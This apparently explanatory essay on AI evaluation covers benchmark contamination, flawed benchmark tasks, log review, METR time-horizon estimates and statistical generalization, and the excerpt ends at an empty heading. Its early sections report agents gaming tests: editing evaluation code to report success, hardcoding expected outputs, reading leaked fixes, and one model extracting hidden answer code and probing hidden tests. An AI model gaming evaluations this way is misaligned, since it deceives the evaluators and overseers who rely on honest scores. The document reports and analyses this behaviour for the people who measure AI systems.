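Most language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination. A contaminated model can recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Agents with internet access can also look answers up. Kirgis and colleagues describe some that found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers.

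Other agents find shortcuts inside the test environment. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, but The Decoder reported that the environment apparently contained each project's complete history, including later versions of the code. The model read the existing fixes there. In other cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents changed the evaluation code to report success, or wrote programs that returned the expected outputs without doing the computation.

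Such a pass may still be evidence of some capability. An agent that passes a bug-fixing test by breaking into the scoring system has shown a skill that a security evaluator would want to know about, but the test's evaluator has learned little about whether it can fix bugs.

The best protection against contamination is a set of questions that neither the developer nor the model has seen. Evaluators can keep questions private, write new ones after the model's training has ended, or compare the model's scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. To prevent or catch shortcuts, they can cut off internet access, remove old answers from the environment and use automated scanners to look for suspicious behaviour.

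Repeating a test independently can show whether a reported score is accurate, but it doesn't establish that the model has the capability. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs and found that most matched closely, so systematic exaggeration appears to be rare on that benchmark. But both used the same questions, so if a model had memorized the answers, both scores would be too high.

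Models also differ in how readily they take shortcuts. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the CheatBench benchmark to measure this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. Cheating is a propensity, but it affects measurements of capability because the same loophole will produce more false positives for one model than for another.

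### A benchmark with both kinds of error

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

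OpenAI, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), described an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function with a specific name that the problem never mentioned.
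- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so the best score was already close to the most a model could fairly earn.

A model's memory of the problems could raise its score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't clearly specified in the problem. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, for up to 15 turns per problem, to test what they remembered. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original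 fix or exact details of the problem.

The two flaws make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the problem never gives, a capable model can write a good fix and fail, while a model that remembers the original fix passes. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memorization had added to the scores. It also audited only problems that a model often failed, so it had little chance of finding tests that were too easy to pass.

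OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken. Engineers judged that the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the tasks, was tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of those, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

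OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But it published examples that outsiders can check, and the flaws are easy to see. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the instructions specified one space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two.

### Reading the logs

Evaluators can't tell from a score whether an agent solved a problem or found the answer in a file. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read the log, which records what the agent received, each step it took and what it submitted. They recommend deciding first which inference to check with the logs, since that determines how much evidence is needed. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, but showing that a behaviour changes the success rate requires reliable labels for both successes and failures.

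Most logs are too long for people to read in full, so evaluators often use a language model to label them according to written criteria. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the labels against human judgements, then comparing how often a labelled behaviour, such as taking a shortcut, occurs in successful and failed attempts. If nearly all the shortcuts occur in failed attempts, they can't have raised the score much.

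The researchers tried this on the τ-Bench airline test. They began with tasks that agents almost never completed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively badly, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the logs and judged whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the marking. One tool that should have upgraded a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

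On the other 25 tasks, agents had an average 40.0% chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts, compared with 20.8% on the full set. The original score had therefore understated their performance by nearly 50%. The two averages imply that agents had less than a 2% chance on the flawed tasks, which made up half the benchmark.

The corrected figure of 40.0% still has weaknesses. The researchers removed the flawed tasks instead of repairing them, so nobody knows how the agents would have done on working versions. If the working versions would have been harder than the remaining tasks, 40.0% is too high. The researchers also searched only failed runs, so they couldn't find tasks where wrong answers passed.

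The automated judges also made mistakes. By the researchers' own standard, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found over 90% of the flawed tasks, but about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and about a quarter of those Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged were sound. Human reviewers also disagreed on some tasks. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24, and the two human reviews agreed on 41 of the 50. An automated judge therefore seems most useful for choosing which logs a person should read.

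In 13 of the sound tasks in the same logs, the simulated customer pressed for something the policy didn't allow. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, a deployment risk that their similar overall scores didn't show.

One objection is that this doesn't remove the problem, because evaluators now have to trust the judge that reads the logs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that checking a log for a specific behaviour is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a decent judge. The judges' errors on the airline tasks suggest that this is true only when people check the results.

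### When the score depends on cheating

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

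To estimate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks and records how often the model completes each one. It then fits a curve:

probability of success = σ(a − b × log t)

Here, t is the time the task takes a person, a and b are numbers fitted to the results, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which a equals b × log t. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

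The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI with the logarithm of the time they take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Equal proportional increases in the time horizon therefore don't represent equal gains in ability. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

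METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

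METR scored these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model that cheated on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure risks a false negative and counting it as a success risks a false positive. Excluding such attempts avoids assuming either, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

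The most direct remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. Clearer instructions might also help, because METR thinks the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how much a model cheats. The higher estimates would be more believable if the model then completed the long tasks without cheating. As usual, a failure would not prove that the model lacks the capability.

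METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on other evidence. Benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress led it to believe that the model wasn't far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had provided the benchmark scores, and it had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR wrote that OpenAI's review hadn't changed the conclusions, and it warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

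In November 2026, METR released an updated measurement with tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should help measure models that are too capable for the old set, but they also give a model more chances to find a shortcut. METR's post on the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

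## Estimating performance on cases that were not tested

Evaluators who are satisfied that a model has a capability still have results only for the cases they tested. To predict how it will do on other cases, they have to assume something about how those cases resemble the tested ones. They can assume fairly little if the new cases are further questions of the same kind, but they have to assume more when the phrasing, scaffold or grader changes, or when the target setting has a different mix of cases.

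For example, an airline might test an agent on 200 customer questions, of which 160 are routine and 40 are unusual. The agent correctly answers 144 of the routine questions (90%) and 16 of the unusual ones (40%), so its overall score is 80%. The standard 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. The conclusions the airline can draw from this result depend on which untested questions it wants to estimate performance on.

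### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The 80% could describe how well the agent does on these 200 questions or how well it would do on all questions like them. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

The best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be 80%, but the margins of error differ. If the agent always gave the same answer to the same question, it would get the same 160 of the 200 questions right every time, so its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 80%. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because another 200 questions might be easier or harder.

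Real agents vary from one run to the next, so both quantities are uncertain. With n questions and k runs of each, the variances of the two estimates are:

benchmark accuracy: W / (n × k)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × k)

W is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, and B is the variance in the agent's success rate from one question to another. When answers are simply right or wrong and the average is 80%, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If B were 0.10 and W were 0.06, the airline would get these margins of error:

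| Runs of each question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 3.4 points | ± 5.5 points |
| 5 | ± 1.5 points | ± 4.6 points |
| 50 | ± 0.5 points | ± 4.4 points |

More runs can reduce the margin for benchmark accuracy almost to zero. After the first few runs, they hardly affect the margin for generalized accuracy, because the airline has still tested only 200 questions. The table shows that the standard formula is right for generalized accuracy but too cautious for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the framework, reports the same result for real models. An airline that ran each question only once couldn't calculate the benchmark margin, because it would have no repeated answers from which to estimate W.

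The choice matters most when someone compares two agents. If a second agent scored 84% over five runs, with similar margins of error, it would clearly be better on these 200 questions. The airline would be much less sure that it was better on other questions, although comparing the agents question by question might help if both tended to get the same ones wrong. NIST notes that some pairs of models in its data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

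### A model of question difficulty

Keller and colleagues recommend analysing benchmark results with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. The simplest model of this kind for right-or-wrong answers is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d, where d ~ Normal(0, τ²)

In this equation, p is the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1. The equation is closely related to item response theory, except that the difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution with variance τ².

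The model is called "mixed" because it contains both fixed and random effects. A fixed effect belongs to something the evaluator chose deliberately and wants a result for, such as a particular AI model. A random effect belongs to something that represents many others like it. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with a fixed effect for each question and a random effect for each paper. The comparison's conclusions therefore extend to similar papers, but not to other questions about them.

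To get generalized accuracy from the equation, the evaluator averages p over the bell curve of difficulties. The result differs from the accuracy on a question of average difficulty. If a and τ are both 2, an AI model has an 88% chance of answering such a question correctly, but its accuracy across all questions is about 77%. Its accuracy falls more on the hard questions than it rises on the easy ones, because it is already close to 100% there.

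The equation would fit the airline's results badly because its questions fall into two groups, not one bell curve. The airline could add a fixed effect for unusual questions. It could also use each group's results to help estimate the other's, as *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends for evaluations with little data. This framework, from the UK AI Security Institute, groups questions by subject and subjects by broader domain, then moves results based on few questions towards those of related groups. This makes estimates for small groups more stable, but it can hide a real weakness if a group is less like the others than the evaluator assumed.

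### Results for 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied the mixed model to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods. Averaging several runs per question narrowed the intervals around these estimates somewhat, and the mixed model narrowed them further.

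The extra precision depends on the model's assumptions. In simulations, where the right answer was known, the intervals were reliable when the assumptions fitted the data. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against their results, but they can't check whether a benchmark's questions are a fair sample of the wider set.

The analysis also found that chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were especially difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels were inaccurate even for people. An evaluator who sorts cases by human judgments of difficulty may therefore misjudge which ones are hard for a model.

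On BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83% on both a task about simple tables of data and a task that asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another. More runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task, while new questions would improve it more for the table task.

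Generalized accuracy covers all the questions that a benchmark's writers could equally have included. That set is hard to define, and results can change when someone writes more tasks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems' time horizons on two versions of METR's test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven systems are too few for a precise figure, but the comparison suggests that even a revised test from the same organization can change the measured gaps between models.

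### Predicting more attempts than anyone ran

An airline may also want to know how often its agent would handle the same request correctly many times in a row. This depends on how the agent's success rate varies across requests, as well as on the average. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every request would succeed five times in a row 33% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of requests and always fails on the rest.

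Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate this distribution from a few runs. They assume that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, or a mixture of several. With a single curve, the chance that all k attempts succeed is:

B(α + k, β) / B(α, β)

B is the Beta function, and α and β set the shape of the curve. If α is 4 and β is 1, the average success rate is 80% and the chance of five successes in a row is 44%.

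Taking the observed success rate on each question at face value overestimates the chance of a long run of successes. An agent with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly will sometimes get it right five times out of five. The evaluator would then record a success rate of 100% and predict that the agent would succeed 60 times in a row, when the true chance is about one in 650,000.

Tironi and colleagues tested their method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark. They made predictions from five runs of each task and checked them against 80 recorded runs. They predicted two measures of performance over 60 attempts, one for succeeding every time and another based on succeeding at least once. The average error fell from 14.8 points to 6.6 on one group of mathematics tasks, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions. Measuring the quantity directly was more accurate when the evaluator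 had already run enough attempts to do so.

Their results also show that estimates are much less precise when there are few questions. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 95% intervals from five runs were 25 to 30 points wide. The method assumes that repeated attempts are independent, which would not hold if an agent remembered earlier attempts or a customer reacted to them. The tests covered only reasoning questions.

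### Splitting the variance among its sources

The evaluator could have chosen different questions, phrased the instructions differently, or used a different scaffold or different graders. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, published in book form in 1972, to deal with the same problem in educational testing. The theory splits the variance in scores among its sources instead of treating all error as one quantity.

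The method has two stages. In the first, the evaluator varies several conditions at once, for example by giving every question in several phrasings to several graders, and estimates how much variance each source contributes. In the second, the evaluator uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be. Leaving out interactions between the sources, the variance of the average score is:

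Q / n_q + P / n_p + S / n_s + G / n_g + E / N

Q, P, S and G are the variances due to questions, phrasings, scaffolds and graders. Each is divided by the number of those items in the test. E, the remaining noise, is divided by N, the total number of graded answers. Adding questions reduces the first and last terms but not the others.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied this approach to two very different tests. The first used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three AI models judging whether each response was safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Another 16.7% arose because the judges disagreed about particular responses, and 12.4% because changes in the grading prompt affected the judges differently. The average effect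 of the prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

The second test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. Differences between questions within the same subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, while the three terms involving prompts accounted for only 2.7%. An evaluator with more money to spend should therefore add judges in the first test and questions in the second. Neither breakdown is a guide to agents, whose scaffolds could matter far more. Messing's framework counts each scaffold as a different version of the prompt, but neither test compared scaffolds.

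The breakdown can save evaluators a lot of work. On the safety test, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Comparisons between systems raise a further problem. A judge that is equally strict with every system doesn't affect their ranking, but one that favours a particular system does. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, therefore splits the variance with the AI system as the thing being measured. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches:

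A / (A + J)

A is the variance due to real differences between systems, and J is the variance due to judges favouring different systems. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a common minimum. Because J doesn't depend on the number of questions, adding questions can't raise a single judge's reliability above this limit.

Anand estimated the limit from about 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, it was 0.60 with a panel of nine AI judges, one of them deliberately weak, and just under 0.80 with six current models as judges. The scoring method had an even larger effect. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, the limit was 0.986 in a smaller comparison of 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so the evaluator had to test both orders.

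### Why one setting cannot reveal the variance between settings

The airline tested its agent with one scaffold, which may have raised or lowered the score. The agent would score 80% if it averaged 80% across all suitable scaffolds and this one was neutral, but also if it averaged 70% and this scaffold added 10 points. The airline can't use the 200 answers to tell which is true, because the same scaffold affected all of them.

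The usual formula for the variance between settings makes the same point:

sum of (setting average − overall average)² / (number of settings − 1)

With one setting, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Because 0/0 is undefined, the airline has no estimate of the variance and can't conclude that it is zero.

Ignoring the variance across scaffolds makes the margin of error too small. Suppose the agent's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across scaffolds. With 200 questions, the standard formula would give a margin of 5.5 points, but the correct margin for a claim about suitable scaffolds in general would be about 11. With 20,000 questions, the standard formula would give 0.6 points, while the correct margin would still be 9.8. The airline's nominal 95% interval would contain the true average about 67% of the time with 200 questions and only 9% with 20,000. Messing found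 the same pattern in simulations, where intervals that omitted the variance from prompts and judges became less reliable as the number of questions grew.

Testing in a second setting lets an evaluator estimate how much performance varies between settings, but only very roughly. If performance across settings follows a bell curve and sampling error is negligible, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 32 times the estimate from two settings. With ten settings, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. An evaluator who can test only one setting could use an estimate from elsewhere, such as Epoch AI's comparison of scaffolds on a coding benchmark, but a customer-service agent might be more or less sensitive to changes in setting.

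The settings must also really differ. When Anand first repeated each judgment, the service that passed requests to the judges returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8% of the time. This made the judges appear perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers. Similarly, five scaffolds that share most of their code would give an evaluator less information than five independent ones.

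An evaluator doesn't need to estimate how much performance varies between scaffolds if the deployed agent will use the same scaffold as the test. The airline could then treat the scaffold as fixed and limit its claim to that scaffold. It would still have to account for everything that will change, starting with the questions customers ask.

### A different mix of cases

In the test, 20% of the questions were unusual. Suppose the airline plans to send the agent half routine and half unusual questions, because its website already handles many of the routine ones. Even a perfect estimate of the agent's accuracy on the test's mix would then be wrong for deployment. The airline can correct for this by giving each type of case its share in the target setting:

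target accuracy = sum over types of (accuracy on that type × its share in the target)

For the even mix, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%. The margin of error also grows, to about 8 points:

1.96 × √(0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 160 + 0.5² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 0.08

Half of the new estimate depends on only 40 questions, and the accuracy on those questions has a margin of error of about 15 points. If the airline had known the deployment mix in advance, it could have split the same total number of questions into 100 of each type, and the overall estimate would have had a margin of about 5.6 points.

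The airline also has to estimate the share of each type of request. If the even mix came from a random sample of 100 customer requests, the true share of unusual ones could easily be 45% or 55%. The agent's accuracy differs by 50 points between the two types, so an error of that size would shift the estimate by 2.5 points. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the margin from 8 points to about 9.

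A different mix of questions can also change which agent is better. A second agent that answered 82% of routine questions and 60% of unusual ones would score 77.6% on the test, slightly below the first agent's 80%. In deployment, it would score an estimated 71%, compared with 65% for the first agent. An airline that saw only the overall test scores would probably choose the wrong agent.

### When reweighting is justified

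The reweighting formula requires that the test included every type of case in the target setting and that the agent's accuracy on each type is the same in both settings. Any difference in overall accuracy then comes from the mix of case types, which the formula corrects for.

The second condition can fail even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose half the unusual test questions were about changed flights and half were about group bookings, and the agent answered 70% of the changed-flight questions correctly but only 10% of the group-booking questions. Its average on unusual questions would be 40%. If all the unusual questions in deployment were about group bookings, its accuracy on them would be 10%, and its overall accuracy would be 50% instead of 65%.

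The airline could prevent this by treating changed flights and group bookings as separate types. But each type would then have only 20 test questions, and at an accuracy near 40%, the margin of error would be about 21 points. Narrower types make it more plausible that accuracy is constant within each type, but each type has less data and some type is more likely to have none.

Choosing types of cases to reweight by also requires knowing why the agent fails. Suppose an airline's customer service agent does worse on night messages in the test because most of them came from passengers with cancelled flights, whose problems are harder to solve. The time of a message then predicts failure in the test but doesn't cause it. If another airline receives more night messages only because it serves more time zones, reweighting by time of day would lower the agent's estimated performance there, even though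 that airline's customers might have problems that are no harder.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a theory for deciding when such a correction is valid. They study "transportability", which means carrying over a causal effect from an experiment to a population where researchers can only observe. An example would be using an experiment at one company to estimate how much an AI assistant speeds up work at another. When Z stands for the types of workers and certain conditions hold, the formula becomes:

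P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all types z

P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y for workers of type z when the experimenter gives them the assistant. P\*(z) is the share of type z workers in the target population, which the asterisk marks. The notation do(x) distinguishes the effect of giving people the assistant from the results of people who chose to use it, who might have worked faster anyway.

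To check whether a formula like this applies, the researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks where the two populations may differ. Pearl and Bareinboim's rules then show whether the researcher can work out the target effect from the available kinds of data, and which data that requires. The researcher can do this before anyone collects data. But the result depends on the diagram being correct, and applying the rules won't reveal a difference that the researcher forgot to mark.

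Pearl and Bareinboim complain that discussions of external validity mostly list threats, such as differences between populations, and rarely state the assumptions that would justify a transfer. A researcher who only lists threats looks careful without stating an assumption that others could criticize. This complaint applies to AI evaluations. An airline that reads only that results "may not generalize" doesn't know what it would have to check. It could use a sample of real requests to check the claim that accuracy on group bookings is the same with its customers as in the test.

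Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman, in *Elements of External Validity*, divide the problem by what differs between a study and its target, which may be the people, the treatment, the outcome or the context. In the example of the AI assistant, the second company might have more experienced staff, install a newer version, care about quality more than speed, or organize the work differently. Reweighting by type of worker helps with differences in staff, but it can't correct for differences in the version or the workplace if the experiment included only one of each.

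AI evaluators often have an advantage over researchers who study people, because they can run the same model on a sample of cases from the target setting and compare its accuracy within each type of case. This is harder when the outcome depends on how people respond, because nobody can replay a real customer conversation with a different answer to see what the customer would have said next.

### When the test missed a type

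Suppose 20% of the questions in deployment are about pets, a type the test did not include, while 40% are routine and 40% are unusual. The two tested types contribute 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 52 percentage points to the agent's overall accuracy. Pet questions add nothing if the agent gets them all wrong and 20 points if it gets them all right. From the data alone, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 52% to 72%.

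Accounting for sampling error in the tested types widens this range to about 46% to 78%. Testing more questions of the routine and unusual types would reduce the sampling error, but the 20-point gap would remain because those questions provide no information about pets.

A mixed model can produce a single estimate, but only if the airline assumes that case types are random draws from a population of types. The model would use the variance between the tested types to predict accuracy on the next one. The airline has tested only two types, with accuracies of 90% and 40%, so its estimate of that variance would be almost useless. Pet questions may also differ from the other types in a way that makes the assumption false.

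The airline could instead use what it knows about the work. If it can defend the claim that pet questions are harder than routine ones but no harder than unusual ones, the agent's accuracy on them should be between 40% and 90%, and its overall accuracy between 60% and 70%. It would be better to test the agent on pet questions. If the airline tried 40 and the agent answered 24 correctly, the estimate of overall accuracy would be 64%, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

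The range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every value consistent with the evidence. An airline that needs 80% accuracy can reject the agent without testing pet questions, because even the top of the wider range is below 80%. An airline that needs 60% doesn't know enough to decide.

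### When nobody knows the deployment mix

The reweighting formula requires the share of each case type in the target setting. Mukundan and colleagues object that evaluators often can't justify any such shares for open-ended conversation with a language model. Evaluators can always assign a probability to every possible input, but future conversations won't necessarily follow those probabilities. What users type next depends on their choices, the model's earlier answers, the interface design and the work they are doing. Evaluators can't determine from a record of past conversations how those influences will combine in future ones.

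In the airline example, the estimate would be 80% with the test's mix and 65% with an even mix. If the airline knew nothing about the mix of the two tested types, the estimate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Even that range would be too narrow for a general-purpose chatbot, which also receives types of request that nobody has thought to test. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that a benchmark average can't guarantee performance in the intended use unless evaluators can justify the assumptions that connect the benchmark to that use.

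They also reply that evaluators may be able to defend an assumed mix of requests for a bounded workflow. An agent that only changes bookings for one airline's customers receives a limited range of requests, which the airline can randomly sample. The airline may not need exact shares. If the sample and its experience support a share of unusual requests between 30% and 60%, estimated performance lies between 60% and 75%. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require explicit limits on the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that a claim covers, with evidence linking the tests to those limits. Outside bounded workflows, they recommend testing plausible scenarios and making narrower claims.

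The reply works for many business uses, but the mix of requests can still change. If customers took half of their routine requests elsewhere after the agent's launch, an even mix would become one-third routine and two-thirds unusual, and the estimate would fall from 65% to about 57%. The airline would have to keep sampling requests after release and update the shares used in the estimate.

Some users also choose their requests based on how the agent responds. A customer who discovers that the agent grants improper refunds for group bookings can keep requesting them and tell others. Past requests would then poorly predict the mix of future ones, and the airline would learn more from the agent's accuracy on group bookings than from its average over all cases. The same problem arises with dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep choosing the tasks where a model helps most.

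## Whether a capability carries over to new tasks

Reweighting corrects for a different mix of tasks only if the test included every kind of task in the new mix. Suppose an airline has tested an agent on booking changes and now wants it to handle claims for lost baggage. Both tasks require the agent to question customers, search a database and apply a policy, so its score on booking changes might help predict how well it would handle claims. The airline needs evidence of how strongly success at one task is associated with success at the other.

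### Evidence that links two tasks

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might claim that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Accuracy on the textbook questions is a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that an evaluator can only infer from other measurements. The claim about reasoning goes much further beyond the Olympiad score, so it needs more evidence.

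For the textbook claim, the evaluator mainly needs predictive validity, meaning that test scores predict the outcome of interest. Salaudeen and colleagues accept such evidence even when nobody can say exactly what ability the Olympiad problems measure. The airline could check for predictive validity by giving baggage claims to several agents and seeing whether those with higher scores on booking changes handle the claims better.

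A test used to support claims about a construct also needs convergent and discriminant validity. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same construct, such as experts' assessments of a system's reasoning. It has discriminant validity if its scores do not closely track measures of things that should be separate, such as memorization or verbal fluency. If agents' scores on a test of applying policies correlated as strongly with their spelling scores as with their scores on another policy test, the airline would have little reason to think the test measured a specific skill with policies.

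An evaluator who can't measure the new task may have to reason through a construct, for example by using Olympiad results to estimate a model's mathematical reasoning, then using that estimate to predict how it will do on the textbook task. This requires a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to things people can measure. Psychologists have proposed such theories for human intelligence, but Salaudeen and colleagues write that AI evaluation still lacks one.

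### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. It used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI's summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but its description of the analysis reverses the two figures.

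On either reading, the convergent evidence is much better than the discriminant evidence. A model that ranks high in mathematics usually ranks high in coding too. Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason to combine the benchmarks into a single capability index. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but only 0.46 with the one it fits worst, so it could also fit a new task poorly.

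These correlations still don't show that a particular model will succeed at a particular new task, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If five agents scored 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on booking changes and 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% on baggage claims, the rank correlation would be a perfect 1, but the best agent would fail 95% of the claims.

The choice of models also affects the result. Epoch AI points out that the models with a measured time horizon run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If two benchmarks each measure general capability plus a skill of their own, the ordinary correlation between their scores is:

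G / (G + E)

G is the variance in general capability among the models, and E is the variance in the skill specific to each benchmark. If G is 3 and E is 1, the correlation is 0.75. For an airline choosing among the latest models, G might be only 0.5, which would lower the correlation to 0.33 even though neither benchmark had changed.

Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. Two random orderings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Even with a precise correlation between average scores, the airline couldn't tell which claims its agent would get wrong.

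### Rating what a task demands

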